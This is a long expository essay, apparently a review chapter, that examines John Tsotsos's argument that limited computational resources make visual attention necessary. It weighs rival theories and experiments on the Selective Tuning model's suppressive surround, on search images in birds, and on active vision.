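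The drawback of Rensink and Provan's framework is that almost any performance can be described after the fact as a reasonable trade-off. To test an explanation of this kind, a researcher would have to measure the available time, space and information independently, then show that the proposed trade-off would serve a system with those limits better than the alternatives.

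## Do limited resources make attention necessary?

Rensink and Provan describe several ways for a system to cope with too little time or space: coarser input, coarser output, more mistakes. Tsotsos draws a more specific conclusion. In *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* he argues that the limits on a visual system point to an attentional mechanism, one that exploits knowledge of the particular problem it is solving. Put together from several papers, his reasoning runs as follows:

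1. Visual search in its general form is intractable.
2. A brain has a fixed number of neurons and little time.
3. People nevertheless search quickly, in time that grows roughly in proportion to the number of items.
4. So people must be solving a restricted version of the problem.
5. Attention is what restricts it.

If all five hold, any visual system with resources like ours needs attention.

### A fixed brain and a fixed eye

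The proof for Visual Match relies on images that contain enormous numbers, which weakens the claim that general search is intractable. Even a better proof would not directly show that search is too much work for a brain of fixed size. Intractability describes how the work grows as the input gets larger, but an eye has a fixed number of receptors, so its input never gets larger. Someone would have to calculate how many steps an input of that size takes and compare the result with the number of steps the brain can carry out.

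Even a tractable problem can require more computation than a brain can perform. Searching every local field in a million-pixel image takes about 10²¹ steps in Tsotsos's scheme, over a hundred million times as many as a brain could perform using every neuron. So the argument that limited resources make attention necessary doesn't require NP-completeness, although this figure is for one method and another might need far fewer steps.

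Energy may set a tighter limit than the number of neurons. Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, and Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. As National Geographic's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* explains, he used the cortex's total energy use and the energy a neuron needs for each spike to estimate how many neurons could be active at once. Yet the cells that researchers typically record in human patients fire tens to hundreds of times a second, according to Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant*. If active neurons fired 16 times a second and all the others stayed silent, only 1 per cent could be active at once. Lennie concluded that the true figure might be lower still, and that the cortex needs selective attention to direct its energy to the regions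 a task requires.

The estimate is rough. Lennie scaled up a calculation for rats from *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001), which predicted codes with up to 15 per cent of neurons active at once. The two figures measure different things, since Attwell and Laughlin asked which codes would use energy efficiently and Lennie asked what the energy supply permits. But the gap between them is wide enough to be a reason not to rely on the exact number.

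A cap on activity doesn't by itself require attention either. A network with suitable fixed connections can represent each image with a different small set of active neurons. Even if only 1 per cent of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex could be active at once, that would still be 160 million. Attention becomes useful if energy has to move between regions as the task changes. Lennie thinks it does, and points out that the brain devotes resources to controlling its blood supply locally, which would be wasteful if demand never shifted.

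### From fast search to a restricted problem

In many experiments, people's search times grow roughly linearly with the number of items, whereas Tsotsos's formula measures the input in pixels. The displays usually contain a few dozen items at most, and people sometimes miss the target, so their speed has at least three possible explanations. They may solve a restricted problem exactly or the general problem imperfectly. Or they may use a general method that is slow only on inputs they rarely see, like the informed search that easily handled drawings of random scenes.

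Tsotsos accepts some of this. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* borrows satisficing, Herbert Simon's 1956 term for taking the first option that is good enough. Someone drinking from a glass, for example, doesn't work out which path to the mouth uses the least energy. In the same paper, Tsotsos proposes an executive controller that decides which method to use for each visual problem and how much time to spend on it. Such a controller would let the brain keep the general problem and vary the quality of its answers, rather than restrict the problem in advance.

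### What else could do the restricting?

If people do solve a restricted problem, attention is only one of the things that could restrict it. Local receptive fields and the pyramid, which never change, saved far more work than attention did in the million-pixel example. Learning can also build in permanent knowledge of what scenes are like, and the retina helps by taking in fine detail only near the centre of gaze.

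Attention has an advantage over all of these when tasks vary. Suppose again that a system has 20 kinds of feature, and that no task needs more than five of them. A fixed design could ignore every combination of more than five features, leaving 21,700 of about a million combinations. A system that could also pick the right five features for each task would have only 32 combinations to consider, almost 700 times fewer. No fixed choice of five features would do as well, because the features that identify a red cup are of little use for judging the speed of a car.

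This is a good reason for an animal with many tasks and a small brain to have attention, but it doesn't prove that attention is necessary. A system with room for all 21,700 combinations wouldn't need to choose, and neither would one that only ever performed a single task.

The answer depends largely on what counts as attention. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* applies the word to every mechanism that adjusts or steers the searching involved in seeing and thinking, and sorts these mechanisms into three types. Selection picks something out, such as a location or an object. Restriction narrows the options, for example to the features that matter for the task. Suppression inhibits what would interfere, such as the surroundings of an attended item. Tsotsos also counts advance knowledge as a form of attention, which he calls priming, even when that knowledge is as general as the statistical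 regularities of scenes.

Attention is defined so broadly here that the last premise is almost true by definition. A system that has learned that cups tend to stand on tables has restricted its search, so it counts as attending even if it treats every image the same way. The argument then shows only that a system that can't process everything must leave something out.

The conclusion is stronger if "attention" covers only restrictions that change from moment to moment with the image or the task. Tsotsos often seems to mean this, since he describes his mechanisms as acting dynamically. But intractability is no more a reason for restrictions that change than for permanent ones. The argument for changeable restrictions has to come from the variety of the tasks, which the complexity proofs don't cover.

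### Selecting in order to act

Some psychologists think that attention has little to do with a shortage of processing power. Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann both argued in 1987 that its purpose is to control action. Someone picking an apple from a tree can see many apples at once but has to grasp one, so only that apple's position and size should guide the hand. Ruth Rosenholtz, a vision scientist at MIT and Nvidia, explains in *Visual Attention in Crisis* that Neumann stressed physical constraints. People have two hands and two legs and can say only one word at a time, so the brain must choose what to do and how to do it. A visual system with unlimited computing power would still have to make that choice.

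Estimates of how much information people's behaviour can convey fit this view well. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice between equally likely options. A fast typist, for instance, produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Itti and Koch estimate that the optic nerve carries 10 million to 100 million bits per second. They make the usual capacity argument that attention evolved to handle this information a piece at a time because the brain can't process it all in parallel.

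The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the figure of 10 bits leaves out the constant adjustments people make to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. The typist's count also ignores the exact timing and force of each keystroke. Applying the figure to vision is harder still, because it measures only output. A person who presses a key to report an animal in a photograph conveys at most one bit, but the brain may have analysed the whole photograph to produce it. A bit rate also doesn't measure how many computational steps the analysis took. The gap between input and output shows that the brain discards almost everything by the time it acts, but not that it had to do so early for lack of computing power.

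Van der Heijden and Bem (1997) made the opposition between the two accounts explicit in *Successive Approximations to an Adequate Model of Attention*. They argue that the standard theory makes two errors. The first is circular explanation. Psychologists saw that people perform poorly when they have too much to do, named this "limited capacity", and then used the name as the explanation. Van der Heijden and Bem call this a *virtus dormitiva* explanation, after the doctor in Molière's play who says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue". The second error, bad focus, is to start from a striking but inessential fact. They hold that the essential fact is selection guided by goals and intentions, and that limits on performance are a result of this selection rather than the reason for it.

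The title of Tsotsos's reply in the same journal states his position: "Limited capacity of any realizable perceptual system is a sufficient reason for attentive behavior". He has a good answer to the charge of renaming the facts, because he derives limited capacity from the number of neurons, their response times and the amount of computation in the task, rather than inferring it from people's poor performance. One can estimate all three without an experiment on attention.

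His answer to the charge of bad focus is weaker. Limited capacity could be a sufficient reason for attention without being the actual one, since the need to pick one apple would also be sufficient. And if "attentive behaviour" means selecting some items at the expense of others, limited capacity may not be sufficient, because a system can also cope by keeping a coarse summary of everything.

If attention exists to save computation, the brain should process unattended things less fully, but if it exists to control action, the brain may process them completely and just not act on them.

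### Putting features together

Anne Treisman proposed another purpose for attention. According to the feature integration theory that she and Garry Gelade published in 1980, the visual system registers colours, orientations and other simple features in separate maps, across the whole image at once. It has to attend to a bar's location to see that the bar is both red and vertical. This would explain why a red item stands out among green ones, while a white vertical bar takes effort to find among white tilted bars and black vertical ones.

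Treisman's theory fits with Tsotsos's because the separate feature maps he recommended to save computation also create the problem of working out which colour goes with which shape. If Treisman is right, attention serves partly to solve this problem, and a system that stored its features together wouldn't need it for that purpose.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1982 experiment by Treisman and Hilary Schmidt. They briefly showed people coloured letters with a black digit on either side and asked them to report the digits first and then the letters. About a third of the time, people paired a letter with the wrong colour, far more often than they reported a colour or letter that wasn't there. Treisman and Schmidt had adjusted the display time for each participant until about 10 per cent of the reported features were wrong. Rosenholtz suspects that this produced a "Goldilocks effect".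 With more time people would have made no errors, and with less they would have guessed. At the display times used, they were bound to get some of the features and lose track of which went together, whatever the role of attention.

### Animals in the corner of the eye

Researchers can test how much people see without attention by keeping their attention busy elsewhere. In *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention*, Li, VanRullen and colleagues (2002) showed participants five letters in the centre of a screen, each a T or an L turned at random, and asked whether all five were the same. Other letters covered these after 133 to 240 milliseconds, depending on the participant. While the first letters were visible, a photograph appeared for 27 milliseconds about 6 degrees from the centre, followed by a scrambled pattern. Participants had to release a button if the photograph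 contained an animal.

When they did the letter task alone, participants were right about 77 per cent of the time, and they were right about 76 per cent of the time on the photographs alone. Doing both at once didn't significantly lower their accuracy on either. The same participants could not cope with two apparently simpler tasks in place of the photographs:

| Task away from the centre | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the central letter task |
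|---|---|---|
| Is there an animal in the photograph? | 76% | no significant change |
| Is this letter a T or an L? | 74% | 51% |
| Is this disk red on the left or on the right? | 78% | 51% |

To check that participants weren't briefly shifting attention to the photograph and then back to the letters, Li and colleagues cut the time for the letters by 66 milliseconds. Accuracy on the letter task fell from 77 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent, so participants had no time to spare for the photograph. They could also detect vehicles, which rules out a special sensitivity to animals as the explanation.

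The main experiment had only five participants, including two of the researchers, and each needed more than ten hours of training. Responses to the photographs were 117 milliseconds slower when participants also did the letter task, which Li and colleagues attributed mainly to competition between the two responses.

Later experiments did find that a demanding task makes people worse at perceiving scenes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, Michael Cohen, George Alvarez and Ken Nakayama had people track moving discs, or follow the numbers in a stream of numbers and letters. On the last trial, a scene such as a mountain appeared in the background. The harder the main task, the worse people did on the scene. In *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention* (2011), Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama conclude that the tasks in earlier studies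 had not fully occupied attention.

Stein and Peelen (2017), in *Object detection in natural scenes*, measured how much performance falls when attention is diverted. Participants viewed photographs away from the centre of the screen while counting how many times a central cross dimmed. Having to count reduced their sensitivity to animals and vehicles from 1.21 to 0.89, on a scale where 0 means guessing. For a person with no bias towards either answer, that is a drop from about 73 to 67 per cent correct. With red and green disks, sensitivity fell from 2.28 to 0.57, or from about 87 to 61 per cent correct. Counting accuracy also fell, from about 83 to 61 per cent, so people probably diverted some attention from the cross, and the full effect of diverting attention from the images may be larger. Stein and Peelen found an effect even with the photographs that Li's group had used. The difference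 between the studies may be due to training or to the central task, since the cross could dim at any time over two seconds, while the letters in Li's study were gone in a quarter of a second.

So scenes seem to need some attention, but much less than a two-coloured disk does. Limited capacity alone does not easily explain this, because recognising an animal in a new photograph surely takes more computation than telling which colour is on which side of a disk. One explanation, from *Blinded by the load*, is that familiar scenes and socially important objects such as faces are permanently primed, so they need less activity to reach awareness. This explanation again relies largely on fixed properties of the visual system.

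Tsotsos can explain the result because he distinguishes tasks that a single feedforward pass can solve "at a glance" from those that take more, and puts simple categorization in the first group. He could add that participants knew they were looking for animals, which he counts as attention. Knowing the category does help. When Stein and Peelen told people whether to look for animals or vehicles, sensitivity was 1.16, compared with 0.94 when either might appear. But if preparing for a task counts as attention, no experiment in which people know their task could show that they can see without attention.

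### A year without the word "attention"

Rosenholtz banned the word "attention" in her laboratory for a year to see which findings she couldn't explain without it. She concluded that many experiments on attention had really measured peripheral vision, which is what people see away from the centre of gaze. In peripheral vision, a letter that is easy to read on its own looks jumbled when other letters surround it, an effect called crowding.

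Her laboratory's model of crowding divides the image into overlapping regions that get larger with distance from the centre of gaze. Within each region, it keeps only summary statistics, such as how strongly edges of different orientations occur together. Random images generated with the same statistics as the original show what information this preserves. A street scene remains recognisable as a street, with people, cars and trees. But a patch of white tilted and black vertical bars can turn into one that seems to contain a white vertical bar, so the statistics don't reliably show whether that target is there. The model therefore predicts the slow search that Treisman had attributed to the need to bind features. Rosenholtz reports that in one study, peripheral vision explained 75 per cent of the variation in difficulty across ten kinds of search.

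Peripheral vision also helps explain why different methods disagree about which tasks need attention. Finding one scene among other scenes is hard, but categorizing a single scene while doing a second task is easy. Rosenholtz points out that the search display is much more cluttered.

Rosenholtz gives limited capacity a different role than Tsotsos does. Summary statistics compress the whole image without selecting any part of it. Tsotsos's pyramid also pools information over large regions, but he treats the resulting mixture as interference for attention to clear up, whereas Rosenholtz thinks the brain uses the mixture as it is.

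Other findings can be explained without limited capacity. People search faster and more accurately when a cue tells them which items might be the target. Suppose an observer examines every item equally well but has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking any one distractor for the target. With eight items and no target, the chance of at least one mistake is 34 per cent. If a cue rules out all but two, it is 10 per cent. John Palmer and colleagues showed in 1993 that this kind of observer, with unlimited capacity, could explain their results. Bates and Jacobs (2021) found that a limited-capacity observer fits data from two such experiments just as well, if it compresses the image in the best way for the task. Such cueing experiments therefore can't settle whether limited resources cause the effect.

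Rosenholtz still accepts some limits. Li's participants could tell the disks apart in peripheral vision until they had to judge the letters as well, so the information was available and something else limited their performance. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, had already proposed a limit on the complexity of decisions. Each image can be treated as a point in a space whose dimensions are its features. A flat boundary may be enough to separate animals from everything else, but another task may need a boundary with many twists. Two yes-or-no tasks done at once have four possible outcomes, and separating them usually takes a more complicated boundary than either task alone. "Complexity" here refers to the shape of the boundary and not to the number of steps in a computation, so the proposal has no direct connection with NP-completeness.

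In this theory, people choose a task, and what they perceive is the answer. No gate lets only some items through. Rosenholtz allows that one could call the choice of task "attention", in which case all perception requires it. Attention would then be necessary for much the same reason as it is under Tsotsos's wide definition.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published thirty commentaries on her article, many of which rejected the idea of a crisis. Posner (2025), in *Building attention on a firm foundation*, argues that existing research can accommodate her findings on visual search. Alban Bornet, Michael Herzog and Adrien Doerig objected that her model loses too much information to explain how people recognise faces in some high-contrast, two-tone pictures. Chapman, Addleman and Störmer (2025), in *In defense of attention*, argue that decision boundaries can't replace perceptual selection,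 and doubt that anyone can test a limit with no exact definition.

Rosenholtz replied that she had never denied that people need some mechanism like attention, and that a model can be wrong in places and still be useful. She agreed that decision complexity needs a precise measure, and suggested a way to test one. Researchers could measure how complicated a boundary each pair of tasks requires in a trained neural network's internal representation, then check whether the pairs that people find hard to combine require more complicated boundaries.

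## What does the Selective Tuning model predict, and what have experiments found?

Selective Tuning, Tsotsos's own model of attention, predicts where and when suppression should appear in the brain, which makes it easier to test than a limit that nobody has yet defined exactly. The model is mainly meant to undo the side effects of pyramids, especially the mixing of signals from neighbouring items in large receptive fields.

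### Up, down and up again

The model treats the visual areas of the brain as a stack of layers. As *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* describes it, a demanding task goes through these stages:

1. Priming. If the observer knows something about the target, signals from the top of the stack turn down the responses to irrelevant places and features before the image arrives.
2. Feedforward pass. The image drives each layer in turn, from bottom to top.
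3. Choice. The top unit with the strongest response wins.
4. Localization. The winner's inputs compete. The strongest keeps its connection to the winner, and the model suppresses the others. The same contest then takes place among the inputs of that strongest unit, and so on down to the image.
5. Second feedforward pass. The image drives the layers again, without the suppressed inputs.

The table below shows these stages, except priming, in a network wired like the one in the earlier example of blurring and crosstalk. The image contains a target of brightness 81 at position 7, a neighbour of brightness 27 at position 5, and a distant item of brightness 45 at position 2. Each unit starts with three inputs, and for simplicity its response is the average of those still connected to it.

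| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top layer, second pass | – | – | 13 | 11 | 33 | 39 | 81 | – | – |
| Middle layer, second pass | – | 15 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 27 | 27 | – |
| Top layer, first pass | – | – | 13 | 11 | 18 | 24 | 30 | – | – |
| Middle layer, first pass | – | 15 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 27 | 27 | – |
| Image | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |

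On the first pass, the top unit at position 7 wins with a response of 30, of which 27 comes from the target and 3 from the neighbour. Its inputs are 36, 27 and 27. The 36 comes from the middle-layer unit at position 6, which keeps its connection while the other two lose theirs. That unit's inputs are pixels of 27, 0 and 81, and the 81 wins. On the second pass, the top unit's response is 81, which equals the target's brightness and would be the same without the neighbour.

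After localization, pixels 5, 6, 8 and 9 no longer have a route to the winning unit. Pixels 1 to 4 never had one, so the model doesn't block them, and the distant item produces the same responses of 13 and 11 on both passes. In a two-dimensional image, the blocked pixels would form a ring around the target. The resulting profile, which researchers call a Mexican hat, peaks at the attended item, dips around it, and recovers further out.

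Without priming, the network would choose position 7 even if the observer wanted the item at position 2.

### Predictions without numbers

In 1988, Tsotsos predicted the ring of suppression around an attended item. *The Attentional Suppressive Surround* (Yoo, Tsotsos and Fallah, 2018) traces this prediction, and a similar one about feature values, to his fuller account of 1990. For example, attending to vertical lines should suppress responses to nearly vertical lines more than to horizontal ones. By 1995, the model included the sequence of three sweeps (up, down and up again). This sequence implies that attention should affect higher visual areas before lower ones, and that tasks needing more sweeps should take longer.

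When Tsotsos made the first of these predictions, most psychologists thought of attention as a spotlight or as a gradient that fades smoothly with distance, and they had evidence. Cathryn Downing and Steven Pinker, for instance, found in 1985 that people responded more slowly the further a target appeared from where they had been told to attend.

Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes no quantitative predictions, such as particular response times or accuracies. They see this as a drawback of deriving a model from computational principles instead of fitting it to data, but point out that such a model can make predictions nobody would have expected from existing experiments. Without quantitative predictions, however, a ring of almost any width or depth counts as a success. Böhler's (2007) doctoral thesis, *The spatiotemporal profile of visual attention*, which was inspired by the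 model, compared behavioural studies that had arranged items in a circle. Depending on the study, suppression was strongest 20 to 60 degrees around the circle from the attended item, and performance levelled off at 70 to 180 degrees.

### Looking for the ring

In 2003, Florin Cutzu and Tsotsos showed people a circle of letters and asked whether two marked letters were the same. Accuracy was lowest when the two were next to each other, and improved with distance until it levelled off. In another version, a cue drew attention to one position, and people identified letters best there and worst right beside it. In one arrangement, the worst position was about 2 degrees of visual angle from the cued one, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Without the cues, distance made hardly any difference.

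Other laboratories found similar patterns, but Böhler points out two weaknesses in experiments like these. People asked to report on two places may divide their attention between them, or start looking for the second item well away from the first. The most distant items are also often in the opposite half of the visual field, which the brain's other hemisphere processes with partly separate resources. People might therefore do better with distant items even if attention had no ring.

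In 2006, Jens-Max Hopf and colleagues at Magdeburg published evidence of the ring from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Böhler's thesis, which Hopf supervised, describes six MEG experiments designed to avoid both problems. Participants looked at the centre of a screen while nine letter Cs appeared along an arc in the lower right quarter of the visual field. One C was red and the others were blue, and participants reported whether the gap in the red one was on the left or right. On half the trials, an irrelevant white circle flashed around the middle C 250 milliseconds after the letters appeared. Subtracting the response on trials without the flash isolated the brain's response to the flash. The flash always appeared in the same place, so any difference in that response had to depend on where the red C was.

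In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the response was 173 femtotesla (a unit of magnetic field strength) when the target was at the flashed position, 100 when it was one place away and 151 when it was two places away. The response at one place away was therefore 42 per cent lower than at the flashed position and 34 per cent lower than at two places away.

A second experiment, with eight participants, tested whether the red letter itself caused the dip. The display was the same, but in half of the blocks participants ignored the Cs and watched for an X in a rapid stream of letters near the centre of the screen. In those blocks the ring disappeared. Compared with this baseline, attending to the Cs raised the response at the target and lowered it next to the target, which is better evidence of suppression than a dip between two peaks.

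The ring also appeared whether colour or brightness marked the target, and whether the gap was easy to judge (96 per cent correct) or hard (68 per cent). It even appeared with no other letters on the screen. Selective Tuning predicts this too, because the model suppresses the losing connections whether or not they carry a competing signal.

Later behavioural results from Yoo and colleagues are less clear. They asked 38 students to compare two tilted bars that appeared for a tenth of a second, and excluded 11 whose accuracy was below 65 per cent at every distance between the bars. Among the other 27, accuracy was highest for the closest pair, the opposite of what Cutzu and Tsotsos had found. It dropped by 6.7 percentage points at the next distance and recovered by 3.9 points at the furthest. The recovery fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), but was significant on a measure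 that corrects for people's bias towards answering "same" or "different". Only 16 of the 27 showed the pattern individually. When the bars differed by 5 to 15 degrees, accuracy did dip at the closest distance, as Cutzu and Tsotsos had found. Identical bars were easiest to judge when they were close together, perhaps because neighbouring identical bars look like a pair.

Their second experiment tested the more specific prediction that the ring should be as wide as the receptive field of the unit that best represents the target. The ring was wider farther from the centre of gaze, as receptive fields are. Larger items should also have produced a wider ring, but they did not.

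### Does attention work its way down?

Böhler's last experiment, with 16 participants, varied the delay between the letters and the flash. At 100 and 175 milliseconds, the response to the flash did not depend significantly on where the target was. At 250 milliseconds the ring was present. By 325 it was no longer significant, but the response at the target had become stronger than anywhere else, and some of this advantage remained at 400. This order matches the model's three sweeps quite well. The timing is stronger evidence for the model than the ring alone, because there is no obvious reason why a fixed pattern of inhibition between neighbours would appear so late and then disappear.

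Boehler, Tsotsos and colleagues (2009), in *The center-surround profile of the focus of attention arises from recurrent processing*, also found that the ring takes more than 175 milliseconds to appear. In their search tasks, the ring appeared when people had to locate the target precisely, but not when they could identify it without doing so. That fits a model in which the downward sweep locates the target and runs only when the task requires it.

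If the suppression travels downwards, attention should change activity in the higher areas first. Böhler cites early support from several groups, including recordings by Ashesh Mehta and colleagues in 2000. Donohue, Schoenfeld and Hopf (2020) measured the timing in more detail in *Parallel fast and slow recurrent cortical processing mediates target and distractor selection*. They recorded MEG from 24 people who searched for a coloured letter among blue ones, and estimated when target-related activity reached half its peak in each area. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, and the inferior temporal cortex is near the top of the hierarchy.

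| Visual area | Time after the display appeared |
|---|---|
| Inferior temporal cortex | 185 ms |
| V4 and its neighbour VO1 | 195 ms |
| V2 and V3 | 260 ms |
| V1 | 235 ms |

The activity does start at the top, but it reaches V1 before V2 and V3, which lie between V1 and V4. Donohue and colleagues conclude that there are two sweeps, a fast one that goes straight to V1 and a slow one that descends level by level. The fast one seems to matter for behaviour, since V1 activity was stronger on trials with quick responses. People with a larger difference in activity also tended to have a larger difference in speed. The correlation was 0.40, so one difference accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in the other.

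A strict layer-by-layer version of Selective Tuning doesn't predict this order. Tsotsos's lattice of pyramids, in which several paths can link the same two areas, allows a shortcut, but it would allow most other orders too. The measurements should also be treated with some caution, because V1 and V2 are adjacent and MEG can only estimate where activity comes from.

### A ring among directions

The first evidence for the second kind of ring came from a behavioural study, in which Tombu and Tsotsos (2008) found that attending to one orientation suppressed nearby orientations. Yoo, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022), in *Attention to visual motion suppresses neuronal and behavioral sensitivity*, then looked for the effect in single neurons, recording from 78 neurons in two motion areas of two macaques. Each neuron responds best to one direction of movement. Two patterns of moving dots appeared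 inside its receptive field, one always moving in that direction and the other in any of 12 directions.

While a monkey attended to the pattern moving in the preferred direction, the neurons responded least when the other pattern moved about 90 degrees away from that direction. The response was then 22 per cent of the neuron's maximum lower than when both patterns moved in the same direction. When the other pattern moved in the opposite direction, the response recovered by about 5 per cent of the maximum.

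The model predicts this recovery, but the recovery is small, and 90 degrees is a large difference to count as "nearby" when directions can differ by at most 180. The dip also appeared in only one condition. When the monkeys attended to the other pattern, or to a point outside both, the response fell without recovering as the directions grew further apart. That is closer to the older view that attention strengthens a neuron's response in proportion to how well its preferred feature matches the attended one.

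### At a glance, or longer

Tsotsos uses the model's stages to distinguish at-a-glance tasks from more-than-a-glance tasks, which take more than one feedforward pass. One pass is enough only if the object stands out clearly from its background. More-than-a-glance tasks also need the downward sweep, and often further passes. They include telling apart two members of the same category, preparing an eye movement to a target, and searching a display. Categorization, which most computer vision systems addressed when Tsotsos wrote in 2017, is only a small part of his taxonomy.

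The timing evidence supports roughly this division. Leyla Isik and colleagues found in 2014 that a classifier could identify objects from human brain signals regardless of size after about 125 milliseconds, and regardless of position after about 150. Both times are well before the ring at 250 milliseconds. A further pass also seems useful. In 2011, Ying Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on monkey neurons' responses to single objects, then tested it on displays of three. They concluded that attention moves the neurons' activity back towards the pattern the attended object produces alone, much as the second pass does in the nine-pixel example.

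Visual search results fit the model less well. In the model, the cycle repeats until the system finds the target. Böhler's timings suggest that a downward and an upward sweep together take perhaps 150 milliseconds. But he cites estimates from search experiments of only 40 to 50 milliseconds for each extra item, with about 150 as the upper limit. Experiments in which people identify two targets in quick succession give much longer times, from 200 to 500 milliseconds. Selective Tuning can account for fast searches if each cycle deals with a group of items, or if cycles overlap. Both are plausible, but in either case researchers can't infer the number of cycles from the time added by each item.

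The taxonomy is also hard to apply in advance. Each task has easy and difficult instances, so we can't tell how many passes someone needs just from knowing that they are categorizing a picture. We can't tell from a slow response either, because people might take longer over a faint or ambiguous image without making extra passes. The 2009 comparison of tasks with and without the ring is a better kind of test because it uses an independent sign of the downward sweep.

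### Chicks and coloured rice

Lomas and Tsotsos (1992), in *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior*, looked for support outside laboratory studies of human vision. The Dutch ornithologist Luuk Tinbergen noticed that birds overlook a new kind of prey, even when it is plentiful and good to eat, and start taking it only after a few chance encounters. He suggested in 1960 that these encounters give the bird a "search image", which lets it see what it had missed.

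Marian Dawkins tested the idea in 1971 by giving chicks dyed rice grains that were either the same colour as a background of stones or a different colour. Most chicks were slow at first with both kinds, but they were much worse with the camouflaged grains, even though they were almost certainly looking straight at them. In a second set of experiments, chicks that had just eaten camouflaged grains were better at finding other camouflaged grains than chicks that had just eaten conspicuous ones. Dawkins thought the chicks might temporarily shift their attention to whatever cues gave the grains away.

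Lomas and Tsotsos describe a bird without a search image as doing unbounded search and a bird with one as doing bounded search. They take the experiments to show that the distinction is a natural one and that attention makes bounded search possible.

Tim Guilford and Dawkins herself offered a simpler explanation in 1987. A bird that meets camouflaged prey may slow down and inspect each patch of ground for longer, which would help it find anything hard to see, even without an image of a particular prey. According to Lomas and Tsotsos, Patricia Blough's 1989 pigeon experiments contradicted this explanation's main prediction.

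Even if the search image is real, the chick experiments did not measure how the work of vision grows with the size of the image, which is the subject of Tsotsos's theorem. A chick that misses a green grain on green stones may not know which differences between rice and stone to rely on. As with the road-finding program, more computing time might then be no help. The experiments are good evidence that knowledge of a target improves detection, which hardly anyone disputes.

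### What a ring is evidence for

Other models besides Selective Tuning also allow for suppression near an attended item, so Hopf's study does not by itself prove Tsotsos's theory, although YFile, York University's news site, announced that it "proves" the theory when the study came out. Böhler lists several of these models, including Robert Desimone and John Duncan's biased competition model, in which items inside the same receptive field compete to drive the neuron. He argues that the ring follows from the computation itself only in Selective Tuning, and that the other models are merely compatible with it.

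Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, offer a rival model that covers a wide variety of attentional effects. In their model, a neuron's response is its input divided by the combined activity of many neurons around it. Attending to an item increases that item's input, which also increases the number that divides its neighbours' responses. If this pool of neurons extends beyond the attended area but not across the whole image, the result can look like a ring of weaker responses around the attended item, even though the model has no winner at the top and no suppressed connections. The effect depends a good deal on how widely attention spreads. Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci (2025), in *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression*, varied this spread directly by having people attend either to a central moving pattern alone or to its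 surroundings as well. However, they studied how surrounding movement weakens the response to the centre, not how attention to the centre weakens the response to its surroundings.

Recordings from single neurons can also be interpreted in different ways. In *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* (Verhoef and Maunsell, 2016), monkeys shifted attention among items in and around the receptive fields of V4 neurons. Attention appeared to act the same way everywhere, but its effects varied because stimuli excite a neuron at some locations and suppress it at others. *The spatial profile of the focus of attention in visual search* (Hopf, Boehler and colleagues, 2010), a review that Tsotsos co-wrote, concludes that the profile of attention changes with what the observer has to perceive. This could reconcile the ring with older evidence for a smooth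 gradient, but it also makes the prediction of a ring harder to refute.

The results still support Selective Tuning, which predicted the ring when most researchers expected something else. The ring's late onset and its dependence on precise localization also favour the model over those that only permit a ring. The results support the complexity argument much less, because the ring solves a problem that arises in any system with large, overlapping receptive fields. The same interference would occur, and the same ring would help, even if Visual Match were easy and the brain had acquired such fields because they help it recognise objects in new positions. A test of the complexity argument would have to vary how much computation a task requires relative to what the visual system can supply. Of these experiments, Böhler's comparison of easy and hard gaps comes closest, and making the task harder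 did not change the ring.

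## Does moving and looking again make vision easier?

Participants in Böhler's experiments on the ring of suppression kept their eyes on the centre of a screen. Outside the laboratory, people who can't make something out turn their heads, lean in or walk round it. Active vision is the study of systems that choose their own views in this way. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) defines an active perceiver as one that knows why it wants to sense something and then chooses what, how, when and where to sense. In the paper's example, a robot making a Greek salad has to change its viewpoint or move things around because the knife is behind a bowl.

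Rasouli, Lanillos and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-based Active Visual Search for Mobile Robots*, call a search passive, rather than active, if new images don't change how it proceeds. A security camera that sweeps back and forth is passive in this sense, even though it takes many views.

### When another view pays for itself

Every extra view is another image to process, so moving and looking again may not save any work. In *On the relative complexity of active vs. passive visual search*, Tsotsos (1992) concluded that active vision reduces computation only in some cases. The savings come from what Bajcsy and colleagues describe as a "hypothesis sieve". The system starts with a broad hypothesis and narrows it with each image, so later images need less processing.

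Suppose a system stores 1,000 object models, arranged in ten groups that each contain ten sets of ten. An unguided system compares a single image with all 1,000 models. A guided one compares its first view with the ten groups, its second with the ten sets in the best-matching group, and its third with the ten models in the best-matching set, for a total of 30 comparisons. But it must also change its view twice. The table assumes that each change takes either 0.3 seconds, which is about right for an eye movement, or 15 seconds, for a slow robot.

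| Time per comparison | One view, unguided | Three views, guided, 0.3 s per change | Three views, guided, 15 s per change | One view, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1 s | 0.63 s | 30 s | 0.03 s |
| 100 milliseconds | 100 s | 3.6 s | 33 s | 3 s |

Extra views save time when changing the view takes less time than the comparisons it avoids. They add time when comparisons are fast, when movement is slow, or when the new views fail to narrow the hypotheses. For example, three views that each need all 1,000 comparisons require 3,000 in total, three times as many as one view.

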